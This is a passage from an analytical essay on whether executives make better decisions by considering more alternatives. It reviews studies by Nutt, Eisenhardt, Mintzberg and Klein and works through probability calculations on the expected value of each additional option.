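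The last five rows, however, cover the same 133 decisions and average only 66 percent. If 71 of these decisions had several options and a 70 percent success rate, the other 62 succeeded about 61 percent of the time, so decisions with several options still did about nine points better. The two averages should agree, and Nutt doesn't explain why they don't. The row for combined practices also contains an error, since a decision can't be in full use without being in use. His published numbers are too rough to settle the question.

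The perfect record for repeated searches is weaker evidence than it seems. If their true success rate were 80 percent, nine in a row would still succeed about one time in eight. Managers who can ask vendors for bids, learn from them and ask again also probably have more time and money than those who must take the first workable offer.

The way managers introduced a decision made almost twice as much difference as Nutt reports for multiple options. When managers involved the people affected, 80 percent of decisions were still in use after two years, compared with 53 percent when they simply issued an order. People on a task force can suggest alternatives, and they are also more likely to go along with the result, so participation could produce longer lists and longer-lasting decisions even if the lists had no effect.

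Even if considering more alternatives makes decisions last, the reason may not be that the choices are better. Nutt points out that managers can use rejected options to show the merits of the one they prefer. A hospital director may win more support for the same plan by also showing the board two weaker ones. That would raise Nutt's success rate without making the hospital any better off.

Studies that measure results in money avoid this last problem. Heath and Heath describe one in which Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony examined the effect of 1,048 business decisions on revenue, profit and market share. How teams ran the decision mattered six times as much as the quality of their financial analysis. Lovallo and Sibony asked whether teams discussed what was uncertain, heard views that contradicted the senior executive's and involved people who disagreed. Teams that do all this probably also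 consider more alternatives, so it is hard to tell how much the alternatives themselves improved the results.

One small piece of evidence suggests that good management doesn't fully explain why decisions with more options were rated better. Gemunden and Hauschildt also looked at how many questions managers asked while discussing each decision and, according to nishio, found no significant link with how well the decision turned out. If more thorough discussion produced both the extra options and the better ratings, we would expect the number of questions to matter too. But the number of questions is a crude measure of thoroughness, and people may ask the most questions about the worst proposals.

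### Hard problems and hindsight

The difficulty of the problem could distort the comparison in either direction. Nutt treated the number of alternatives as one measure of complexity. If executives consider more alternatives for hard problems, and those decisions also fail more often, a simple comparison makes alternatives look less useful than they are. But some problems leave executives only one option. A company that can't meet next month's payroll may have one lender willing to talk to it, and its decision to borrow is more likely to end badly whatever process it follows. Cases like this make alternatives look more useful than they are.

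Heath and Heath report that Gemunden and Hauschildt checked for this by looking at simple and complex decisions separately, and that decisions with more alternatives turned out better in both groups. The check accounts for complexity, but not for shortages of time or money.

Hindsight is a harder problem. The German managers rated their decisions after learning how they had turned out, so they could easily have mistaken good luck for a good decision. Luck alone wouldn't favor decisions with more options, but the ratings could still be biased towards them if managers thought better of decisions they remembered deliberating over. That seems quite likely, since choosing between two proposals feels more like a proper decision than saying yes or no to one. Eisenhardt asked factual questions about recent or current decisions, which left less room for this bias.

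Other researchers have studied comprehensiveness, or how exhaustive an organization tries to be in making its decisions and fitting them together. This includes generating and evaluating many alternatives. Fredrickson (1984) and Fredrickson and Mitchell (1984) found that more comprehensive firms did better in the stable paint industry and worse in the unstable forest-products industry. But Eisenhardt's results suggest that more comprehensive firms did better in microcomputers, an even less stable industry.

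*Method in the Madness?* (Samba, Tabesh, Thanos and Papadakis, 2021), a meta-analysis of this research, found that more comprehensive decision making was associated with better results on average. This finding is hard to apply to the number of alternatives, because comprehensiveness also includes how deeply people analyze each one. The two don't always increase together, since Eisenhardt's fast teams considered more alternatives but analyzed each less deeply.

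### Experiments

In an experiment, the researcher decides who works with more alternatives, so good managers can't end up in one group because of their own habits.

Heath and Heath cite a 2010 experiment by Steven Dow and colleagues in which people designed a web advertisement. Some made several versions at once before getting feedback, and the others got feedback after each version. Both groups made the same number of versions. The people who worked on several at once produced more varied designs and better final advertisements, which got more clicks. This supports Eisenhardt's point about timing, because only the order of the work differed. It doesn't show what an additional alternative is worth, and an advertisement is much easier to test than a merger.

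Experiments on dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy are closer to what executives do. In dialectical inquiry, one part of a group makes a recommendation, another part develops a rival recommendation from opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. In devil's advocacy, the second part criticizes the first recommendation but doesn't have to offer an alternative. Comparing the two methods gives some idea of whether a rival recommendation helps more than criticism alone.

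Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups of business students who worked on a company case. Both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing good assumptions to the surface, but it didn't lead to clearly better recommendations. When Schwenk (1990) pooled the experiments on both methods, he found firmer support for devil's advocacy. Much of the benefit of a second alternative may therefore come from the criticism it brings. If so, an executive could get much of it by having someone criticize the only proposal, which takes less work than developing another.

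The students in the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision. This affects how to read Nutt's results, because acceptance helps a decision last. A debate between rival proposals could improve the choice but make the organization less likely to stick with it.

Rivals and critics also seem to be more useful when they believe what they argue. Heath and Heath cite an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) in which people who really disagreed led others to produce more and better ideas than people playing devil's advocate did. But at Promise, one of the fast and successful firms Eisenhardt studied, a vice president told her that team members sometimes proposed alternatives they didn't support, just to get the options discussed.

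The source of the additional ideas also matters. Reinig and Briggs (2008), in *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, dispute the common belief that more ideas, other things being equal, lead to more good ones. People tend to keep thinking along the same lines, and a problem may have only a limited number of solutions. An executive who asks the same three managers for a fifth proposal may get a variation on an earlier one.

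The best evidence from real businesses comes from randomized training for entrepreneurs. Camuffo, Cordova, Gambardella and Spina (2020) gave the founders of 116 Italian startups a course on testing a business idea in the market. They randomly assigned some of the founders to a version that taught them to state the theory behind their idea, derive hypotheses from it, test them carefully and decide in advance what result would count against the idea. Over about a year, these founders earned more revenue than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

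Camuffo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 759 firms in four trials. The founders with the scientific training again did better, and they were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make one or two major changes of direction, rather than none or many.

These trials show that teaching people a better way to decide can improve how their businesses do, which comparisons of past decisions cannot establish. But the founders learned to find out sooner whether the idea they had was any good, not to draw up longer lists of alternatives. Many of them considered a second idea only after giving up the first. By Nutt's test, each abandoned idea would be a failure.

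## Why do so few alternatives reach the executive, and who supplies them?

Few alternatives reach the executive mainly because someone settles on one option early, and the people who handle it afterward have little reason to look for others. The early choice may come from a vendor, a consultant, a staff expert, a junior manager or the executive. By the time that option comes up for approval, the alternatives have usually been dropped or were never developed.

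### An idea that nobody would challenge

The founders in the Italian trials learned to test an idea and drop it if it failed. By contrast, the air-conditioning manufacturer in Nutt's 1999 paper spent eight years on a heat wheel so that it could sell another firm's solar heat pump, but the wheel never worked.

The other firm had offered the license during an energy crisis. Once the chief executive accepted the idea, nobody in the company was prepared to question it. The pump was supposed to increase sales, but nobody checked or even discussed whether it would. Subordinates were reluctant to report that the idea wasn't working. The chief executive gave up only when energy became cheaper and the reason for the project disappeared.

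Nutt suggests the company could have asked how to increase sales or what product would go well with air conditioners. Either question has many possible answers.

According to Nutt, managers stick with an idea like this because they have already spent money on it, don't want to start over and feel threatened by admitting failure. Many organizations reward only success. A second alternative therefore gets harder to propose over time, because anyone who suggests one in year six is also implying that the first five years were a mistake.

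Bad news can come out in other ways. Another firm in Nutt's sample tried to make its departments use an information system that a subsidiary had developed and couldn't sell to anyone else. When the department managers refused to take part in a trial, the chief executive offered extra money to any department that would run the new system alongside its old one. The department chosen for the test kept relying on the old system, fed false data into the new one, and cited the resulting malfunctions as proof of a faulty design. The firm eventually gave up.

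Nutt picked these cases to illustrate his argument, and he doesn't report how often subordinates held back bad news. The heat pump is probably an extreme example, since few companies can keep working for eight years on a part that doesn't work.

### Looking decisive

Managers often feel they have to announce a solution as soon as a problem comes up. Nutt found that they favored quick action even when they had no real deadline. Many saw setting an objective as an academic exercise and feared it would make them look indecisive. Their superiors could make this worse by pressing them to take the first idea available, and the press and oversight bodies often sneered at managers who ordered a study instead of acting. Some managers decided this way even though they knew it was a bad way to decide.

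Copying a respected organization is one quick way to get an answer. The head of the University of Minnesota's medical center visited the University of Iowa's to study how it was governed. Iowa's center had a statewide monopoly on advanced care for the poor, which gave it control over a lot of revenue, and its structure had developed to suit that. Minnesota's center faced competition, so Iowa's structure offered it little guidance. Also visiting a hospital in a competitive market might have made the difference obvious.

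Pressure doesn't always reduce the number of alternatives. When the insurer Blue Cross rejected a hospital's proposed charges and said it had too many staff, the hospital's chief executive responded quickly and visibly by setting a cost-reduction target instead of announcing layoffs, and let the department managers work out how to meet it. The hospital then reached an agreement with Blue Cross.

Dewett (2004), in *Creativity and strategic management*, argues that top management teams come up with fewer alternatives when they see an issue as a threat rather than an opportunity, when they have too many issues to deal with, or when power within the team is very unevenly distributed. These hypotheses are plausible, but Dewett doesn't test them. Nutt's account of decisiveness has a similar weakness, because it relies on his interpretation of what managers told him, and he didn't measure how much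 pressure each manager was under.

### The problem as somebody defined it

The Ohio Department of Claims had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its director and staff decided that the problem was how they handled claims, and they began grouping similar claims to process them together. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year to process. The director then happened to discover that a loophole in the law had made it easier to qualify for benefits. The legislature closed the loophole once it learned of it.

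The staff had been looking for faster ways to process claims, so they were never going to consider changing the law. If they had asked why so many claims were coming in, a legal change might have been one of their first ideas. Nutt gives the more ordinary example of a company that thinks it has a problem with its advertising and considers only changes to its advertising.

He adds that defining a problem can make people defensive. Employees who might get the blame work on protecting themselves, which leaves fewer people looking for solutions. In his 1986 paper, Nutt also points out that no test can show whether an executive has picked the right problem. An executive may choose the most conspicuous one, or define the problem to include only the parts of the organization that he or she controls.

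Lyles and Thomas (1988), in *Strategic Problem Formulation*, reviewed five models of strategic decision making and similarly concluded that how managers define a problem limits the solutions they consider relevant. In the political model, groups within an organization compete over the definition because it affects who gets resources later, and the group that wins rules out some alternatives by defining the problem its way. Competition for resources gives the sales and manufacturing executives in Simon's example a motive to disagree, in addition to their different experience.

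Lyles and Thomas cite earlier research in which most organizations redefined the problem at least once. But managers may become committed to their first definition and use new information to support it. In Ohio, a longer backlog could easily have looked like further proof that the department needed to process claims faster.

### Designing a second solution costs too much

Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret studied 25 decision processes for their 1976 paper. In 14 of them, the organization had to design a custom-made solution, such as a new beer for a brewery, a runway for an airport or a laboratory for a university. In each of those 14, it fully developed only one solution.

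Organizations that bought ready-made solutions typically chose from several. In five other cases, the organization modified a ready-made solution. Two of these organizations developed one complete solution and three developed two. Mintzberg and colleagues infer that organizations consider fewer solutions when each one takes more time and money. Finding another product to consider takes little of either, and modifying it takes a bit more, but designing a second solution from scratch can take as much as the first.

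A single finished design can still involve many choices. Designers start with a vague idea of what they want and break the work into smaller and smaller decisions, going back a step when something fails. A brewery could compare three recipes and four bottles but present its directors with only one beer, and the directors might not hear about the rejected recipes.

The finding depends on reports by teams of master's students, who mostly interviewed managers after the decision or near the end of it. Mintzberg and colleagues accept that the reports left out some false starts. These could easily have included half-finished rival designs, but managers would be less likely to forget a design they had paid to complete. The finding that organizations completed only one design is therefore fairly safe, but how many they started is much less certain.

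The effort and expense of considering more options can't explain most of Nutt's cases, though, because managers usually took up a solution that already existed, and looking at a second one would often have taken little more than a few phone calls.

### Solutions looking for problems

The air-conditioning company was offered a heat pump before it had worked out what it needed. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argue that decisions often happen in this order. They were writing about "organized anarchies", organizations with inconsistent goals, whose members don't really understand how the organization works and drift in and out of its decisions. They based the model largely on seven studies of universities but thought it described part of what almost any organization does.

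In the model, problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow through an organization more or less independently. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect the organization to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget. Cohen and colleagues compare it to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The decision depends partly on what happens to be in the can together.

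Cohen and colleagues describe a solution as somebody's product. They call a computer "an answer actively looking for a question" because a vendor, or an employee who is keen on computers, won't just wait for the payroll department to need one but will look for a problem that a computer could solve. If only one person brings a solution when a decision is being made, the executive has only one alternative to consider.

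Cohen and colleagues also built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers over twenty time periods. In each period, decision makers put their energy into whichever of the choices open to them was closest to completion. Problems also moved to the choice closest to completion. Each problem attached to a choice added to the energy that choice required, and the organization made the choice once decision makers had put in enough.

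The organization could therefore make a choice in three ways. It could resolve the problems attached to the choice. It could decide quickly, before any problems became attached, which Cohen and colleagues call oversight. Or it could decide after the problems had moved to another choice, which made the decision easy but resolved nothing. They call this flight.

Across 324 versions of the model with different workloads, structures and orders of arrival, the organization made an average of nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of choices resolved any problems. In hierarchical organizations, important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones.

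The simulation shows how an organization could stay busy making decisions without solving many problems. It doesn't test the idea that solutions look for problems, because Cohen and colleagues replaced individual solutions with a single number, usually 0.6, which set the share of decision makers' energy that had any effect. The simulation therefore can't show how many alternatives an organization would consider, or whether it would choose the first to arrive.

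When Nutt checked the order of events in his 1986 cases, he found that 62 percent began with a problem and moved to a solution, the reverse of what he took the garbage can model to imply. Executives in these cases often had information about poor performance from the start, usually in a form they were unlikely to have made up afterward. Another 35 percent began with an opportunity or an executive's pet idea. Nutt thought that even these executives acted for understandable reasons, either because they saw that an idea was useful or because they wanted to promote themselves.

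Nutt's description of pet ideas still closely resembles the garbage can model. Some executives waited for the right moment and then identified a problem that their idea would solve. Others chose site visits or reading that would make their idea look good. In his 1999 paper, Nutt added that managers sometimes used a decision to introduce a self-serving idea unrelated to the organization's concerns. Their efforts to justify it kept others from looking into anything else.

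The 62 percent could be too high, since people tend to remember decisions as more orderly than they were. But Mintzberg and colleagues found something similar. They classified 14 of their 25 decisions as responses to problems or crises, with no element of opportunity. They also suggest that it can be hard to say whether the problem or the solution came first because managers may be reluctant to take on a problem with no apparent solution, and equally reluctant to use an idea that doesn't solve anything. Managers are more likely to act when they have both.

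Starting from a problem also doesn't mean that managers search widely. In 83 percent of the 1986 cases, they quickly chose the main features of a plan. Many of them must have begun with a real problem and then settled on the first concrete answer. Nutt and the garbage can theorists disagree about how often the solution comes first, but in both accounts the first solution considered has a large advantage.

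### Vendors and consultants

Mintzberg and colleagues found that organizations tended to search familiar sources first and looked more widely if that failed. A familiar supplier therefore has a good chance of being the first to offer a solution, and the search may stop there.

This helps explain why sole-source contracts were so common in the short searches in Nutt's 1986 study. Nutt thought that architects, auditors and similar firms cultivated "consultant loyalty" in their clients, much as advertisers try to create brand loyalty. He also thought that many executives overestimated their ability to recognize a good system.

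Asking for competing bids doesn't entirely solve the problem. A request for proposals has to state what the organization needs, and executives often had to write one before they knew, so every vendor responded to the same premature request. If an organization asks five firms for a faster way to process claims, all five will propose ways to process claims, even if it needs something else.

Vendors also have their own reasons for what they propose. Nutt writes in his 1999 paper that they often sell a system whether or not it fits. Some organizations spent huge sums on data-processing systems with features they didn't need, then had to pay someone else to write the software they did need.

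In the 1986 cases where organizations tried to create something new, Nutt found that processes driven by new ideas were more than twice as common with consultants from the organization's own staff as with outside consultants. Outside consultants tended to offer what he called "corrective" options, which responded to a complaint by modifying what the organization already did, even though these consultants had worked elsewhere and didn't have to defend the client's past decisions.

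He suggests that outside consultants were afraid of offending the client by redefining the problem. Many came from the organization's auditor or from a network of friends and former associates, and they presumably wanted more work. In 1999 he again argued that repeat business makes consultants attentive to what clients want and reluctant to tell them they need something else.

The comparison is based on very few cases. Organizations tried to create something new in only about a dozen of the 1986 decisions, and used inside and outside consultants about equally often, which leaves around six cases of each. The explanation makes sense, but "more than twice as common" could mean five cases rather than two.

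### On the way to the board

In one of Nutt's 1999 cases, a chief executive asked the head of data processing to recommend a new computer, then used the department head's arguments in a presentation to the board. Nutt doesn't say what the board heard about other computers, but it probably learned little about them beyond what the department head had chosen to pass on.

In about 40 percent of the decisions in both papers, executives handed the work to experts and withheld approval until the experts showed that their plan was worthwhile. These experts have to make a convincing case for one plan. Developing a serious alternative would take more time and could weaken that case, so it is easier to leave the alternative out or mention it briefly as something that wouldn't work.

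In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), the British researcher Andrew Pettigrew examined how a gatekeeper, a manager through whom information had to pass, filtered it while an organization was deciding on an innovation. The gatekeeper could filter information moving within the organization and between it and other organizations. Pettigrew argued that uncertainty made filtering easier, which is plausible because people who know little about a new technology can't easily tell what is missing from a report on it.

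*The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (Pettigrew, 1975) covers four computer purchases by a large English organization between 1957 and 1968. Several suppliers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers could shape the outcome to suit their own political position in the firm. Suppliers differed in their access to powerful people and in how well they understood the way power worked there.

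If a board hears about every computer from one manager, that manager can leave all the bids on the list and still make only one look acceptable. The board is then not much better off than if it had a single alternative, though a count of bidders would make these purchases look thorough.

In a study published in 1970, Joseph Bower followed investment proposals through four divisions of a large American company. According to Managing Research Library's *managerial theory of the firm*, which draws on a 1993 article by Bartlett and Ghoshal, Bower found that front-line managers defined the projects and middle managers decided which ones to support. Projects that reached the executive committee with this support were "almost never rejected", so in practice the middle managers usually committed the company's money.

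Such a high approval rate may mean that the executive committee approved whatever it received, or that middle managers knew what it wanted and held back everything else. Top executives had more influence if the second explanation is right. Bower thought that their power lay mainly in the organizational forces that shaped which projects people proposed and supported. For example, a company that promotes managers for increasing sales will probably see more proposals to expand than to close operations. Either way, the committee had few real choices left to make, because any competition between projects had taken place lower in the company.

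Mintzberg and colleagues describe a similar narrowing. When an organization finds more ready-made options than it can study closely, somebody screens them. The screening is usually superficial, meant to remove infeasible options rather than find the best one, and it seems to count against options that nobody has used before. The researchers found little evidence of screening, probably because people dropped options as soon as they came across them.

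The surviving option then goes to senior managers, a board or a parent company for authorization. Mintzberg and colleagues found this step in 14 of their 25 cases, and it usually meant accepting or rejecting the whole solution. The approvers had little time and often knew much less about the proposal than its sponsors, who were biased in its favor. Managers sometimes got around this by judging the sponsor instead of the proposal. That may be sensible when the sponsor has a good record, but the managers still learn nothing about the alternatives the sponsor left out.

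Executives sometimes keep the list short themselves because they have a pet idea. The heat pump company's chief executive, for example, accepted an outsider's idea and stuck with it for years. More often, someone else narrows the list before the executive sees it. A better option may be available even when the list is short. Mintzberg and colleagues recorded six occasions on which a new option turned up unexpectedly during a decision, and on four of them the organization chose it over what it had been considering.

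## How much is one more alternative worth?

A second alternative is usually worth more than any later one, and it is worth most when the options differ widely in value. It is worth less if the options resemble one another or executives misjudge them, and it can be worth almost nothing if an expert thought of the best option first.

### Choosing the best of several

Suppose that a proposal for the loss-making plant can be worth anything from 0 to 1, that all values are equally likely, and that the proposals' values are independent. A committee that takes the only proposal it gets can expect a value of 1/2. If it gets n proposals, their values divide the range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The best proposal lies one gap below the top, so its expected value is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). That is 2/3 for two proposals, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four. The second proposal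 adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20.

The values of real alternatives probably cluster around an average, with a few very good or very bad ones, as in a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

The better of two proposals is worth their average plus half the difference between them. If their values are independent and normally distributed, the difference averages 1.13 standard deviations, so choosing the better one gains 0.56 on average. Longer lists need numerical methods, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results. The best of three is worth 0.85 standard deviations more than a single proposal, the best of four 1.03 and the best of ten 1.54. The best of a hundred is worth 2.51 more, so the last ninety proposals add less than one standard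 deviation.

If the standard deviation is $10 million, the second proposal adds $5.6 million, the third $2.8 million, the fourth $1.8 million and the tenth $0.5 million.

Later proposals are worth more when most options are mediocre and a few are outstanding. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the second proposal adds 1/2 of a standard deviation and the third adds 1/3. The tenth adds 1/10, almost twice what it adds under the bell curve. This may describe a firm looking for a new product, but probably not one choosing a payroll system.

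These figures also assume that the committee must adopt one of the proposals. If it can leave the plant unchanged, and that is worth as much as an average proposal, the right to reject a single proposal is worth 0.40 standard deviations. A second proposal then adds 0.28 instead of 0.56. If leaving the plant unchanged would be disastrous, the right to reject is worth little, and the second proposal is again worth close to 0.56.

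### Does probability explain Nutt's results?

The success rates usually quoted from Nutt's 1993 work are 48 percent with one alternative and 68 percent with several. *How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, a one-page University of Texas at El Paso paper by Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, derives rates close to both using only probability.

They assume that a company has one major competitor and succeeds if its best project is better than the competitor's. If each considers one project, the company succeeds 1/2 of the time. If the company considers two and the competitor one, each of the three projects is equally likely to be the best, so the company succeeds 2/3 of the time. In general, a company that considers n projects against the competitor's one succeeds n/(n + 1) of the time.

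The match doesn't prove much. With two competitors instead of one, the same reasoning gives 1/3 and 1/2, which are far from Nutt's numbers. Many of his cases came from hospitals and public agencies, and he didn't measure success by whether a decision beat a competitor. Some of his decisions with several alternatives may also have had three or more, for which the predicted rate is at least 3/4.

Biney and colleagues suggest that the rate with one alternative is slightly below half because the competitor sometimes considers two, which cuts the company's chance from 1/2 to 1/3. But a competitor with two alternatives would also cut the chance of a company with two, from 2/3 to 1/2. If 29 percent of competitors considered two, the predicted rates would be 45 percent with one alternative and 62 percent with two, which match the observed rates somewhat less well than the earlier predictions did.

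The calculation also assumes that the extra project causes the success, which Nutt's comparison can't show. And if success means beating a competitor, a second project gives no advantage once the competitor has two as well.

### Ten versions of one idea

Ten proposals from the same planning unit may all depend on the same demand forecast. If that forecast is wrong, all ten lose value.

Correlation measures how closely the values of two options move together, from 0 for independent options to 1 for options that always rise and fall by the same amount. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses a standard formula for normal values that all have the same correlation, r. Each value is the sum of a part shared by all options, multiplied by √r, and a part of its own, multiplied by √(1 − r). The shared part is the same whichever option the committee picks,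 so its choice can only improve the individual part. The gain from choosing the best option is therefore the gain for independent options multiplied by √(1 − r).

| Number of options | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

Choosing the best of ten options correlated at 0.9 yields a gain of 0.49 standard deviations, less than choosing the best of two independent options. It takes 17 options with that correlation to match two independent ones, and even a hundred yield a smaller gain than three independent ones.

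The source of the next option can therefore matter much more than the length of the list. An eleventh option correlated at 0.9 with the other ten adds about 0.015 standard deviations, while an independent option of the same average quality adds about 0.35.

The value of another option depends on how closely its outcome is correlated with those of the other options, which is hard to judge from their descriptions. Retooling the plant and sharing it with a partner firm look like very different plans, but both may fail if demand for the plant's products doesn't recover. Selling the plant to a property developer wouldn't depend on that demand.

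### The winner tends to disappoint

So far, we have assumed that the committee knows what each proposal is worth. In practice it has only estimates, and the highest estimate is especially likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average.

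Suppose that three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and that each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so a decision maker who chooses that alternative will get, on average, 0.85 less than expected. With thirty such alternatives, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations.

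The problem is smaller when the alternatives differ in true value. Smith and Winkler also simulated choices among three such alternatives. When the true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision maker chose the best alternative 73 percent of the time, and the winner fell short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When they were two apart, the figures were 92 percent and 0.21. The shortfalls come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, because a mistake in the original simulation had put them at only 0.22 and 0.05.

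Errors in the estimates also reduce how much the committee gains from more options. If values and errors are both normal and independent, the true gain is the gain without errors multiplied by the correlation between estimates and true values. When the errors vary as much as the true values do, that correlation is 0.71. The best-looking of ten options is then worth 1.09 standard deviations more than average instead of 1.54, although its estimate will be about 2.18 above average. More options still lead to a better choice, but the chosen option also falls further short of its estimate. Executives who notice only the shortfall may wrongly conclude that they should have considered fewer options.

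A longer list can make the choice worse if the staff have a fixed amount of time for analysis. Suppose they have less time for each option as the list grows, so the variance of the error in each estimate (the square of its standard deviation) rises in proportion to the number of options. If the error from studying one option alone would be as large as the spread in the options' true values, the gain is 0.33 standard deviations for two options and 0.46 for four, and it peaks at 0.48 for six before falling. Under these assumptions, four options provide nearly all the benefit.

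Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to combine each estimate with what people knew beforehand. This moves each estimate toward the average for options of that kind, and moves unreliable estimates further. For example, suppose the values of proposals have a standard deviation of $10 million. A carefully studied proposal seems $10 million better than average, with a typical error of $5 million, while a rough idea seems $20 million better, with a typical error of $20 million. After adjustment, the studied proposal is estimated at $8 million above average and the rough idea at $4 million above. The rough idea may still deserve more study, because it could turn out to be much better than the other proposal.

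*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a Bayesian solution similar to Smith and Winkler's that the post's author helped publish a year after theirs. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, evaluated another method of adjusting estimates at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. A company that runs many similar tests can learn how far its winners usually fall short of their estimates, but a board considering its first merger has to guess because it has no earlier mergers to learn from.

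### Acting on the first workable option

The calculations above assume that the second option is as good on average as the first. If it is one standard deviation worse on average, adding it gains 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.56. If it is two standard deviations worse, it gains only 0.05. Considering just one option can therefore be sensible for someone who usually thinks of the best option first.

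The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders often work this way. In his chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), he describes a commander who saw a fire in the laundry chute of a four-story apartment building. The commander sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them, and he saw smoke from under the roof. He stopped the attack, ordered a search for residents and called for more help.

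In Klein's explanation, experienced people recognize what kind of situation they are in and think of a typical response. If they have time, they imagine carrying it out, adjust it if they foresee a problem, and turn to another only if they can't fix the problem. The commanders insisted that they weren't comparing options, and Klein found that they rarely contrasted even two. They were satisficing, and their first idea was usually good. Klein thought they could have lost control of the fire while searching for the best option.

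In Klein's first study, commanders with an average of 23 years' experience relied on recognition, rather than comparing options, at 80 percent of 156 decision points, which included trivial ones. In a later study limited to unusual decisions, the share was 58 percent for experts and 46 percent for novices. Time pressure wasn't essential, since experienced design engineers with no urgent deadline relied on recognition in 60 percent of their difficult cases. Klein counted a decision as a comparison if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, so he may have underestimated how often people relied on recognition.

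These percentages measure how common the method is among experts, not whether it works better than comparing options, and they rely largely on what people said about their own thinking. The results for wildfire teams suggest that the method may be less common in the kinds of decisions executives make. The teams used recognition in 56 percent of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39 percent of organizational decisions, such as whether to relieve someone of command. Klein also found that people compared options more often when the information was abstract, when groups disagreed or when they had to justify the choice, all of which are common in a boardroom.

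*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) proposed a related rule: people who know a task well should choose the first option they think of. Good options come to mind early, so the ones they add later are mostly worse.

Later chess experiments support the rule for very strong players but not for weaker ones. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study of 34 players, including grandmasters, in which move quality fell from the first move players thought of to the second and third. Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players, who had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list others and then four minutes to work out which was best. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move as their final choice in only 37 percent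 of cases. Stronger players also listed more moves than weaker ones, although Raab and colleagues had expected them to list fewer.

### Can executives trust their first idea?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment, set out to explain why some experts have good intuition and others don't. They concluded that good intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable clues, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn those clues. Larrick and Feiler likewise say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experts need a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

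Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. A fire commander finds out within minutes whether the water is reaching the fire, and sees many fires over a career. Long-term political forecasters don't meet them, and Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that has no basis.

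Strategic decisions often fail both tests. An executive may oversee only two or three large mergers in a career, each one different, and wait years for the results. By then the economy and the competition have changed, and nobody knows how the rejected options would have turned out. Some large decisions are more repetitive. A retailer opening its two-hundredth store has sales figures from the first 199, so an experienced manager's first choice of site may be very good. But that experience may not help much in deciding whether to start selling online.

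In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Klein, Klein said that market entry, acquisitions and research investments don't take place in highly predictable environments. He still thought these decisions had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, as long as they imagined how each option could go wrong. Kahneman was more doubtful, partly because executives might not consider what competitors were doing.

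So executives have some reason to start with their own best idea, but much less reason than a fire commander has to stop there.

### Decisiveness

While executives wait for another proposal, the plant keeps losing money, a buyer may withdraw, and the staff developing the proposal can't do other work. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence that good executives care about such delays. The researchers interviewed twenty heads of organizations within US federal departments and agencies. Experts on government had nominated ten of them as outstanding, and the researchers chose the other ten at random.

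Kelman and colleagues expected the outstanding executives to seek more information and dissent. The two groups were mostly similar, drawing on about five kinds of sources on average. But seven of the ten outstanding executives stressed decisiveness, compared with one of the others. One of the seven recalled advice from Colin Powell, the former secretary of state, to start forming a decision with 30 percent of the information and make it at 70 percent.

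Kelman and colleagues suggest that gathering more information helps up to a point, after which delay makes success less likely. They didn't count alternatives, so their study can't show where that point is. They also relied on the executives' own accounts, and noticed the difference in decisiveness only during the interviews. When they later asked everyone to rate their preference for decisiveness on a ten-point scale, the averages were 6.8 and 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

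The nominations are another problem because the experts may have chosen some executives partly for seeming decisive. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people associate leadership with decisiveness. Decisive people can still consider more than one option. All ten outstanding executives could describe a time when new information changed their minds before a decision, and the fast teams Eisenhardt studied considered several alternatives at once.

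### When to stop looking

Another option is generally worth looking for as long as its expected gain is greater than the cost of finding and evaluating it, including the cost of delay.

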